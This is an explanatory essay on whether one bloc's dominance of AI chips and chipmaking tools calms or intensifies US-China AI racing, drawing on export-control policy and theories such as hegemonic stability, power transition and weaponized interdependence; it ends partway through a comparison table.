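# Does one bloc's dominance of AI hardware calm or intensify great power racing?

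## AI hardware, the two sides and what counts as racing

The United States and a few partners, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, supply most of the world's advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China, the only other country whose AI companies come close to the American ones, depends on that supply, and Washington restricts its access. As a result, China has far less compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China, but that its models were only six to nine months ahead.

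Many officials in Washington speak of AI as a race with China. That worries AI safety researchers, because testing takes time, and a developer who fears losing to a rival has a motive to skip it. People disagree about whether one side's dominance of AI hardware weakens or strengthens that motive.

### The chips and the machines that make them

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics and games. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that work in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor has a modest number of versatile ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market,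 specialised its chips for AI. The units it added in 2017 each performed 64 multiply-and-add operations per tick of the chip's clock. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, OpenAI's GPT-4 still took about 25,000 GPUs to train, and a leading model in 2030 could take millions. American firms design the best accelerators, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan.

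High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the numbers that an accelerator works on. Manufacturers stack several memory chips and set the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. The need for HBM has grown because processors have sped up faster than memory, and a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM.

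A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits by directing light, via a patterned mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern and add new material, layer after layer. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer circuits. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. According to CSIS, less than 1 percent of the source's energy reaches the wafer and initial costs were above $100 million, so many people in the industry, including Intel, doubted that EUV would ever be viable. The Dutch company ASML persisted and is now the only firm that sells EUV machines. It still competes with Japan's Nikon and Canon in DUV.

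Few firms can do any of this, partly because of the cost. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and the customers are few, so a newcomer would have to spend as much as the incumbent for a share of the same sales. Experience probably matters more. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, an error at any of them can ruin it, and engineers learn to keep errors rare through years of production. Experience is also a barrier in the software that turns a circuit design into instructions for the factory, a field where American companies lead. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea as the main American partners in chipmaking machinery and factories.

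China has its own chip industry. In 2022 its leading manufacturer, SMIC, surprised experts by making 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV machines. It split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, though every extra exposure adds time and another chance of error. Huawei designs accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, but Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

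Chips are also only one layer of the technology. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared China with a broad bloc of the G7 countries and their partners across eight layers. They rated the bloc dominant in semiconductors and cloud data centres, China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and the two sides even in AI models. China can therefore retaliate. In July 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirements on chip-design software after Beijing agreed, in exchange, to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

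Neither side is a single decision-maker. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. American companies therefore make most of the important decisions about pace and testing, and they compete with one another. A lab with a comfortable lead over every Chinese developer may have an American competitor a few weeks behind it. In China, according to Segal, the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it.

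### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before certain goods, software or services go to certain foreign buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It lists controlled items by technical measures, such as a chip's total processing performance. It also keeps a register of foreign organisations called the Entity List, and sellers need a licence to supply these organisations with goods that others may buy freely. The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on how officials treat applications. They normally refuse under a "presumption of denial" but may well agree under "case-by-case review". BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review,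 which weakened the control but kept the licence requirement.

American rules also cover many goods that no American company sells. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Coverage also depends on the destination and buyer. If a Chinese company designs a powerful accelerator and orders it from a factory in Taiwan that uses American etching machines, the factory needs an American licence to deliver the chips, although both companies are foreign. A factory that ignored the rule would risk penalties and the loss of its American supplies. The rule covers practically the whole advanced market because, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary on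 the 2022 rules, every high-end chip has some direct or indirect connection to the United States.

Chinese developers can still get around the rules by renting chips over the internet from a data centre in another country, so the chips never cross China's border. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has since November 2026 required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Washington has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking machines into line with its own.

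### Being ahead and keeping a rival behind

"Dominance" can mean that a country's firms invest more and build better chips than anyone else's, or that the country tries to keep its rival from getting such chips (denial). American policy pursues both. The Congressional Research Service describes the policy's aims as sustaining the American lead and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. CSIS calls export controls "just one half of a paired strategy"; the other half is industrial policy and partnerships that widen the lead.

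Even without export controls, higher spending would keep the United States ahead for some time. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Changes in export rules or their enforcement can increase or reduce denial without any change to the factories. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that a proposed loosening of the American rules would cut the performance gap between the best chip on the market and the best that restricted countries may buy from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote rental, together with an end to licences for one of Nvidia's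 stronger chips, would double the compute gap in 2027.

There are good reasons to think that a lead and a policy of denial could have opposite effects on a rival. A lead gives the leader time, and the rival can attribute it to commercial success. Before 2018, American firms were ahead and sold China a wide range of chip technology. Denial takes away the rival's means of catching up, but the rival can also infer something about the leader's intentions from it, and the rival's own chipmakers face less foreign competition at home. Much of the disagreement is about whether China lacks the motive or the means. American Compass holds that China "already has the motive to close that gap" and that American sales would provide the means. The timing partly supports this, since Beijing set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, well before the main controls. But denial could have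 strengthened that motive. Governments budget very differently for a national emergency than for a long-term industrial goal, and the 2014 plan cannot show which kind of budget China would have had without denial.

### Speed, precautions and agreement

From here on, "racing" means speeding up development, or cutting precautions, because a rival might get there first. By this definition, a company that hurries to please its investors is not racing China, even if it tells Congress that it is. Arguments about racing also tend to conflate three outcomes that can change independently.

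One is speed, meaning how fast each side's best systems improve. Speed differs from effort, because a government can double its spending on chips and its labs' progress can still slow if they have lost access to the best hardware.

Precautions (testing, safety research, security and deliberate delay) lower the risk from a system but slow its development. How much they slow it is disputed. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that the concrete safety rules under discussion would shift the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that is anywhere near right, neither a laggard nor a leader would gain much speed by dropping such measures. A pause slows development much more, because every month of delay is a month of lost progress.

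Agreement depends on whether the two sides' governments can settle on limits and whether each can believe that the other will keep to them. A meeting of diplomats is evidence only of contact.

A hypothetical case shows how one policy can help with one of these and harm another. A lab in the weaker country plans to train a model for four months and then test it for two. The stronger country halves the lab's supply of chips, so training now takes eight months. To make up time, the lab cuts testing to a week. The model comes out more than two months late, as the stronger country wanted, but with far less testing. A lab in the stronger country might use the extra two months to test its own model more carefully, and the weaker country's government might walk out of safety talks in protest. Release dates alone would not show these effects on testing and talks.

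Something similar may have happened in 2026, after Anthropic, an American AI company, introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Goujon and colleagues judged that shared fear of such models was nudging Washington and Beijing towards a common framework for controlling their release, and perhaps towards a credible safety dialogue. These models also intensified American calls for tighter chip controls on China.

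### Two answers and what would count for each

Those who expect dominance to calm the race argue that a side far ahead can be more cautious and still keep its lead. A side too far behind to catch up by rushing has little to gain from cutting corners and something to gain from limits that also bind the leader. Such limits might be easier to enforce if there are few suppliers. This view has some support from hegemonic stability theory, which predicts order when one state is strong enough to supply it, and from power transition theory, which predicts that war is most likely when rivals are near parity. Rhodium Group attributes another argument for this view to Anthropic and many American hawks. They reason that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China slows too, and chip controls are the way to ensure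 that it does.

Those who expect dominance to intensify the race focus mainly on how states react to being denied chips. They argue that a state that cannot buy chips will decide it must make them, whatever the expense, and that once it sees AI as a matter of national survival, it will treat testing as optional. It also has reason to refuse limits, since a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. The leader may see its advantage as temporary and rush to use it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has made part of this case, arguing that tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance. His argument is about chips, and little of it concerns safety. Both camps have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

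The two answers lead to different expectations about each outcome:

| Outcome | Evidence that dominance calms | Evidence that dominance intensifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | American labs accept longer schedules when the gap widens; Chinese spending on chips stays on its earlier trend after new controls | Chinese spending jumps above its earlier trend after new controls; American labs hurry because they expect the lead to shrink |
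| Precautions | Testing increases on the leading side and holds steady on the lagging side | Chinese labs cut safety work and blame the shortage of compute; American labs cut theirs to protect the lead |
| Agreement | Beijing seeks limits when it is furthest behind, and Washington offers them | Beijing suspends talks over new controls, or demands their removal as the price of any limit |

Timing alone is weak evidence that dominance calms or intensifies racing. Chinese spending on chips was already rising before the controls, American labs also compete with each other, and a frightening new model can prompt both safety talks and tighter controls in the same month. Better evidence comes from comparing the same labs before and after a particular rule, or an industry affected by the controls with one that wasn't.

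## What theories of power predict

Both answers draw on theories that political scientists and economists built to explain trade, money and war between great powers. Applying them to AI means using claims about tariffs or battles to infer how fast rivals will develop AI, what precautions they will take or whether they will reach agreements. That inference is often the weakest part of the argument.

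### A leader that pays for order

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) recounts that the economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the slump was so deep and so long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Kindleberger thought the leading country had to keep its market open to other countries' goods, lend abroad for the long term when business is bad, and supply emergency cash in a crisis. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger 1988) describes how a financial panic spread from Austria to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States in 1931, when no country supplied that cash. The new Bank for International Settlements was too small to stop the panic, the Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more, and Washington and Paris did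 not yet see a foreign panic as their responsibility.

Economists call this kind of stability a public good. No one can keep a country from enjoying it, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the others, so each would like someone else to pay. Suppose that stopping a panic costs 10 and is worth 12 to the largest country and 1 to each of ten small ones. The largest country gains 2 even if it covers the full cost, so it does, and the small ones pay nothing. If that country declines until the rescue is worth only 8 to it, it stops paying and the panic spreads, although the countries together would have gained from stopping it.

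Political scientists such as Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner soon argued that a dominant state supports an open world economy for the sake of its own wealth and security, and that it may force others to go along. In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) describe the basic contention more broadly, as the claim that the distribution of power among states largely determines what kind of international economy they have.

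Gilpin also explained why such an order decays. The most powerful states set rules that suit themselves, but power grows faster in some countries than in others, and a rising state tries to change the rules as long as it expects to gain more than it loses. An order therefore lasts until some state is both unhappy with the rules and strong enough to change them. In a later essay on hegemonic war, Gilpin treated the uneven growth of power as the driving force of international relations.

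Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted that a hegemon often helps to create international rules but argued that the rules can outlast its dominance. Maintaining an arrangement is easier than creating one, so cooperation can continue in conditions that would have been too hostile to start it. Keohane also distinguished harmony, in which each side's self-interested policies happen to suit the other, from cooperation, in which governments adjust their policies to reduce an actual or potential conflict. By this definition, two rivals that each test their AI models for their own reasons are not cooperating. They need an agreement only where self-interest would lead one of them to skip the tests.

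If dominance matters mainly for creating rules, a hardware leader should write them while its lead is wide, because the rules may outlast it. But the rules Keohane studied were American arrangements with allies, who depended on the United States for protection and wanted to trade with it. China has neither of these reasons to accept American rules on AI.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, challenged the claim that a single state has to lead. He pointed out that the theory assumes the issue is a public good and that states cannot organise themselves to pay for it jointly. In the example above, suppose the rescue is worth 8 to the largest country and 7 to the second largest. Neither will pay the full cost of 10 alone, but if they split it, both gain. Neither can stop paying and still benefit, because the rescue would then collapse. Snidal also used formal models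 to show that a hegemon's decline can leave the states as a group better off than at the height of its power, with a fairer division of the gains. The historical evidence for the theory is also patchy. Krasner's own account of trade fitted only three of the six periods it covered.

### Would a leader supply safety to a rival it is shutting out?

For AI, the theory is encouraging only if safety is a public good, and only some parts of safety are. If testing stops a lab from releasing a model that would have helped someone start a pandemic, every country benefits and no government can exclude its rivals. A good method for testing models can serve any number of labs at once, but its inventor can keep it secret. Chips are private goods, since a chip in a Virginia data centre is not available to a lab in Hangzhou.

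Safety from AI accidents depends partly on the least careful developer. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the richest landowner cannot keep the island dry by raising one stretch. Similarly, if a careless lab in China or the United States releases a dangerous model, extra testing in the other country does not undo the damage. A hegemon that wants to prevent such accidents has to raise its rival's standards or keep the rival from building anything dangerous.

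Denial is an attempt to do the second, and it works only while the laggard cannot build dangerous systems. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, as Wang estimated, then a capability that alarms US officials in January will probably be in Chinese hands by the autumn. Denial on that scale gives the leader time, and its value for safety depends on how the leader uses it.

A hegemon has a selfish reason to help its rival with safety, because it would also suffer from the rival's accidents. The United States could refuse to sell China chips and still share test methods, accident reports and advice on protecting dangerous models from theft. But some safety techniques also make a model more useful (a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product), so sharing them would narrow the hegemon's lead. Help can also encourage carelessness. Kindleberger noted that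 banks which expect a rescue tend to lend less prudently. Similarly, a lab that expects other countries' defences to contain its mistakes has less reason to look for them. Neither problem seems large enough to rule out sharing accident reports or tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

Above all, Kindleberger's leader kept access open when others were in trouble. A policy of denial does the opposite, so the United States and its partners look more like the coercive hegemon that Gilpin and Krasner described, which uses access as a reward and a threat. Keohane cited studies of international crises, along with experiments and simulations, in which mixing threats and rewards often produced more cooperation than persuasion alone. These findings support the argument, which Rhodium Group attributed to Anthropic and many American hawks, that chip controls can make China accept a slower pace.

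A punishment changes behaviour only if the target can end it by complying. China would have a reason to accept verified safety testing if Washington offered to loosen chip controls in return, but not if Washington means to keep its lead whatever China does. The 2025 exchange of chip-design software for magnets shows that the controls can be negotiable, although that deal did not cover safety.

Kindleberger's account of the 1930s also centered on a country that was able to lead but unwilling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents something similar in American AI policy, where officials have treated safety oversight as a handicap in the race with China. President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. A government that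 sees precautions as a burden to avoid at home is unlikely to fund them abroad.

Snidal's small group of cooperating states may fit AI better than a lone hegemon does. Only two countries train the most capable models, so each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce common standards, such as watermarks, distinct hardware or safety protocols, to distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones. Companies would join partly to avoid losing access to lucrative markets. A bloc that controls the chips could exclude those that refuse by withholding chips from them.

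The hardware bloc is a small group, and its members face the usual problem of sharing the burden. Keohane writes in *Hegemony and After* that scholars know leadership is costly, that other states have incentives to shirk, and that the leader's burden therefore tends to grow. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that gives up a Chinese customer loses revenue because of a policy designed in Washington, so each member has a reason to let the others enforce it.

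### Hierarchy, parity and dissatisfaction

Power transition theory comes from the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who set it out in *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). Organski pictured the world as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it, and many weaker states at the bottom. A state's power depends on how many people it has, how productive they are, and how well the government can draw on their output. The argument then goes as follows:

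1. Power shifts mainly because countries industrialise at different times, and outsiders can do little to prevent it.
2. The dominant state and its friends run the international order and are satisfied with it. Some rising states, which had no part in making the order, are not.
3. A dissatisfied state that is far weaker than the leader cannot expect to win a war, and the leader has no need to start one.
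4. As the dissatisfied state draws level, each side can believe that it would win. Major war is then most likely.

Ronald Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, in *Power Transitions* (2000), define parity as the period when a challenger has between 80 and 120 percent of the dominant state's power. Douglas Lemke, in *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), added that the global hierarchy contains smaller local ones, each with its own leader and order. In Lemke's account, Beijing might care less about who leads the world than about who sets the rules in East Asia, where Taiwan's chip factories are.

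Power transition theory and hegemonic stability theory both expect peace when one state is much stronger than the rest and danger when rivals are about equally strong, but for different reasons. In Kindleberger's hegemonic stability theory, the order holds because the leader pays for things that everyone needs, while in Organski's power transition theory, it holds because most strong states like the order and the ones that don't are too weak to fight.

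In this theory, war requires both parity and dissatisfaction, and chip controls may delay the first while increasing the second. A state barred from buying such an important technology has a new grievance against the existing order. It can do little about that grievance while the gap in power is wide, but if the gap later closes anyway, the challenger reaches parity more dissatisfied than it would otherwise have been. By this logic, denial lowers the risk of war if it lasts indefinitely, or if the leader uses the extra years to make the challenger more content. Tammen and colleagues favoured the second course, urging the United States to draw China into the existing order before parity came. The worst option would be to delay parity by five years while deepening the grievance.

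It is also unclear whether the gap that matters is in hardware or in overall national power. Organski was writing about the strength of whole nations. China's economy is well under 80 percent the size of the American one at market exchange rates but already larger at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices. The two countries may therefore be close to parity in general power even though one dominates hardware. Denying China hardware postpones the dangerous period of near-parity if compute becomes the main source of power. Otherwise, that period has already begun, and denial only adds a grievance.

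He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, doubt that a power transition has to be violent. They point to the end of the Cold War, when one of two superpowers collapsed without a major war. Nuclear weapons deter the United States and China from attacking each other, and advanced technology spreads quickly enough that neither is likely to hold a decisive advantage for long. The exception would be if one great power or coalition monopolised a foolproof offensive capability, which they consider unlikely in the near term. A bloc that tried to use its chips to gain a lasting monopoly on powerful AI would be attempting something close to this.

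Even if nuclear weapons make war too dangerous, they do not remove the motive to get ahead. Two governments that cannot settle their rank by fighting may try to settle it through technology, and the theory's reasoning about parity carries over fairly well to that contest. A laggard two years behind gains little by skipping a month of tests, but one that is a month behind might gain first place. (Formal models of races make this exact, under assumptions that matter a good deal.)

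Scholars also disagree about who starts the war. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack shortly before overtaking the leader, while *The War Ledger* placed the war after the overtaking. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argued that the dominant state usually starts it because it fears that it is in deep decline. If Copeland is right, the United States is more likely to act first as the compute gap narrows, since American officials who expected to lose the lead by 2030 would have a reason to use it while they still could.

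### Balancing and the security dilemma

Balance-of-power theorists expect one side's dominance to intensify competition. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that without a world government, no state can count on another for protection, and a friendly neighbour may become hostile. A state that grows far stronger than the rest is therefore a danger to them, whatever it intends, and they respond by building up their own strength or joining forces. In AI, the equivalent would be a Chinese drive to make chips at home and find partners outside the American bloc. The theory implies that China would try harder as the hardware market became more one-sided, and that a rough balance would be calmer.

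William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that balancing makes no sense when one state is so far ahead that no likely effort or alliance could match it. Whether this holds for AI depends on how Beijing sees its chances of catching up. A sevenfold gap in compute might look hopeless, but a gap of six to nine months between models does not, so China seems close enough for the effort to look worthwhile.

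Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. This would explain why Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands work with the much stronger United States instead of resisting it. It also implies that China might tolerate a lead that came from better products but resist one used against it, in which case denying it AI hardware would provoke it more than the other bloc's dominance does.

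The security dilemma explains how two states that want only to be safe can still end up in a race. When one state protects itself, the other becomes less safe and responds, leaving both worse off. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence.

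AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the two are so deeply integrated, and often so alike in function, that inspectors could not separate them without seeing a state's military and economic secrets. An accelerator that helps a hospital read scans can also help an army find targets, so American officials who fear the military use restrict the whole class of chip. Chinese officials see this as an attack on Chinese industry in general and plan accordingly.

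But this kind of dilemma exists only if both sides would settle for safety. If the Chinese leadership wants to overturn the order in East Asia, American restraint will not reassure it, and selling it chips will strengthen it. Hawks and doves in Washington often agree about how arms races work but disagree about whether China has that goal. China's spending on chips and its military doesn't settle the question, because a frightened state and an ambitious one would both spend more.

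Analysts also disagree about what makes a race unstable. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, thinks the danger lies in a long period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Each side would have to guess how far the other has got. Kreps concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be steadier than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on transparency, and denying a rival chips discourages it, because a lab that relies on smuggled chips or a rented data centre abroad has a strong reason to hide how much compute it uses.

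### What a state expects from trade

Liberals have long argued that trade brings peace because war would interrupt it, while realists have argued that it brings conflict because states fear dependence. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argued that either can be true, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. A state that relies on imports has much to lose from a quarrel if it expects to keep buying them, but if it expects to lose access, it faces decline, and its leaders are more willing to take risks while it is still strong.

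Expecting a cut-off can make a domestic chip industry worthwhile for China even while imports continue. Suppose a year of imported chips is worth 10 to China, but a sudden cut-off would cause a loss of 20 because its firms would have built their plans around those chips. If Beijing puts the chance of a cut-off at 10 percent, depending on imports is worth 7 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20), which is better than a domestic industry that only breaks even. At 50 percent, depending on imports is worth −5, and the domestic industry is the better choice.

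If the theory is right, China's behaviour under export controls depends less on which chips it may buy this year than on which it expects to be able to buy five years from now. The move to case-by-case review in 2026 let officials approve some sales but left them free to refuse later ones, so it gives Chinese planners little reason to slow their own chip programme. They would need a commitment that the next administration could not easily undo, and American law makes that hard to give.

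One reply is that Beijing's expectations were already poor before the main controls, so the controls could not have lowered them much. China's 2014 chip strategy fits that reading. A state can also want self-sufficiency desperately and still fail to achieve it, because chipmaking takes years of production experience. Copeland's theory is about what leaders want to do, so it does not rule out such a failure.

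Under the theory, a state that fears for its supplies may also try to take them by force. Copeland's best-known example is Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, after the American oil embargo. The equivalent for chips would be China seizing Taiwan, but that would probably gain China very little compute. Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines, spare parts and materials, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work.

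### Networks as weapons

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how some states gain power over trade. Global networks tend to develop a few large hubs because each new participant gains most by connecting where others already are. Banks, for example, join the payment system that other banks use. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can watch the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut off an opponent, which they call the chokepoint effect.

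Chipmaking has hubs of this kind, and the foreign-direct product rule extends American authority over them. ASML's EUV machines are an obvious chokepoint. The panopticon effect gets less attention, though it may matter more for safety. As long as China's labs depend on foreign chips, outsiders can estimate the labs' compute from sales records, factory output and the locations of data centres. An agreement to limit large training runs would need such estimates.

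Each use of a chokepoint also gives the target a reason to find alternatives. Once China makes enough accelerators at home, the United States will be less able to cut China off or see what it is doing. By this argument, a government that expected to need the hub to secure and verify an agreement on limits might avoid using it to deny chips.

Some hubs, however, are very hard to bypass. Banks can join a second payment system fairly quickly if they have a reason to, but demand alone does not produce an alternative source of EUV machines. The leverage may last for many years, though holding it in reserve has little value if it will be obsolete by the time its owner wants to use it. China also has chokepoints of its own, in rare earths and magnets. Two states that can each cut off the other may learn to leave trade alone, or they may spend their diplomatic effort negotiating the removal of one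 restriction in return for another, as in the 2025 bargain over magnets and software.

### A bid for monopoly as a reason for sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the argument furthest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and their reasoning depends on four claims:

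1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate or disarm the others.
2. Rivals would notice a serious attempt to get it first.
3. They could stop the attempt. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could attack a data centre or its power supply, and in the last resort missiles could destroy it.
4. They would run the risks of doing so rather than submit to domination.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a bid for AI monopoly invites sabotage, and that a state which understands this will not make the bid. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and describes it as a source of stability. It does not object to hardware leads as such. It also recommends tighter control of chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

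In this theory, a wide compute gap has two effects. It alarms the laggard by making a monopoly look more achievable, and it gives the leader a reason to go slowly, because the laggard could sabotage its work. Which effect dominates depends on whether each side knows what would provoke the other to sabotage. A hardware leader that announced a plan for permanent superiority would be closer to provoking it than one with the same number of chips and no such plan.

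James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, disputes the claim about disarmament, arguing that even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one blow. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering a warhead. AI would not provide a perfect defence either. If a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI can always retaliate, it has much less need to bomb data centres.

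Karl Mueller points out in the collection that a government may attack if it believes, even wrongly, that its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. He describes three ways the leading state can prevent this. It can protect its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or improve the laggard's situation through openness or shared technology. Threats are weakest against covert attacks, because the victim may not know who was responsible. A bloc that has chosen denial also cannot easily promise to share the technology it is withholding, so it has given up part of the third method.

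The claim that rivals would notice in time is just as doubtful. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but a lagging rival might learn too late of a decisive advance that came from running better algorithms on existing chips. Fear of missing such an advance might lead it to strike on thin evidence. The sabotage argument therefore gives a hardware leader a good reason to avoid talk of monopoly, but much weaker grounds for expecting a calm standoff.

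### How much a lead in chips is worth

All the arguments so far assume that leadership in AI hardware brings national power. Jeffrey Ding questions this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Many theories of rising powers focus on leading sectors, new industries in which one country makes the breakthroughs and collects the profits. Ding argues that the technologies that changed the ranking of nations were general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which raised productivity only as they spread through the whole economy over decades. The countries that gained most were good at spreading a technology, usually because they trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use it, and were not always the leading inventors.

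If AI follows the same pattern, being first to build a powerful model matters much less than Washington and Beijing think. A six-month lead or a few months' delay for testing is trivial in a process that lasts thirty years. Both governments could then be careful at little risk, and the country behind would have less to fear from the leader's advantage in chips.

Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about precautions from the opposite premise, that AI spreads fast. The argument that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead works only if the lead lasts, the rules slow development much, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. Abiri disputes all three. On the first, the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A country that dropped its safety rules for such a lead would soon lose the lead and might not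 get the rules back.

Hardware complicates both arguments. A lead in compute may outlast a lead in models, because a data centre cannot be leaked or copied the way a model's design can. Compute also affects diffusion. Hospitals and factories need chips to run AI, so a country short of chips will spread the technology more slowly, however many engineers it has. Denying China chips could therefore hurt its long-run growth even if it barely delayed its next model.

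A more serious objection to Ding's pattern is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to improve itself. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of fading. The skilled engineers that diffusion depended on in the past might also matter less if AI can do their work. Ding's history is good evidence about technologies that people had to learn to use, but AI may be an exception. Governments that believe a decisive lead is possible will race for one even if they are wrong.

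### The predictions compared

The table shows what each theory implies for speed, precautions and agreement. Only the entry on sabotage comes from work mainly about AI. Most of the others apply ideas about trade or war to AI development.

Power transition theory and balancing theory disagree most sharply about a narrowing gap. Organski's power transition theory implies that racing should get worse as China catches up, while Waltz's balancing theory implies that it should ease. The theories also differ on the timing of the response to tighter denial of hardware. A coercive hegemon expects concessions, but trade expectations theory predicts a crash programme soon after the announcement, and power transition theory predicts the worst trouble years later, if the laggard draws level after all.

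| Theory | Wide compute gap | Narrowing gap | Denial tightened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hegemonic stability, benevolent leader | Speed: leader can afford to slow. Precautions: rise on both sides if the leader shares its methods. Agreement: likely, under its leadership. | Speed: rises. Precautions: fall unless rules already exist. Agreement: old rules can survive, new ones are hard to create. | Speed: no clear prediction. Precautions: suffer if help with safety stops too. Agreement: harder. |
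| Hegemonic stability, coercive leader | Speed: leader sets the pace. Precautions: laggard adopts what the leader demands. Agreement: on the leader's terms. | Speed: rises as the laggard resists. Precautions: laggard drops imposed rules. Agreement: decays. | Speed: laggard slows. Precautions and agreement: improve only if compliance brings relief. |
| Power transition | Speed: laggard gains little by sprinting. Precautions: steady. Agreement: the leader's order holds without much bargaining. | Speed: rises on both sides. Precautions: fall. Agreement: hardest if the challenger is dissatisfied. | Speed: laggard slows and parity recedes. Precautions: steady at first. Agreement: harder later, as grievance builds. |
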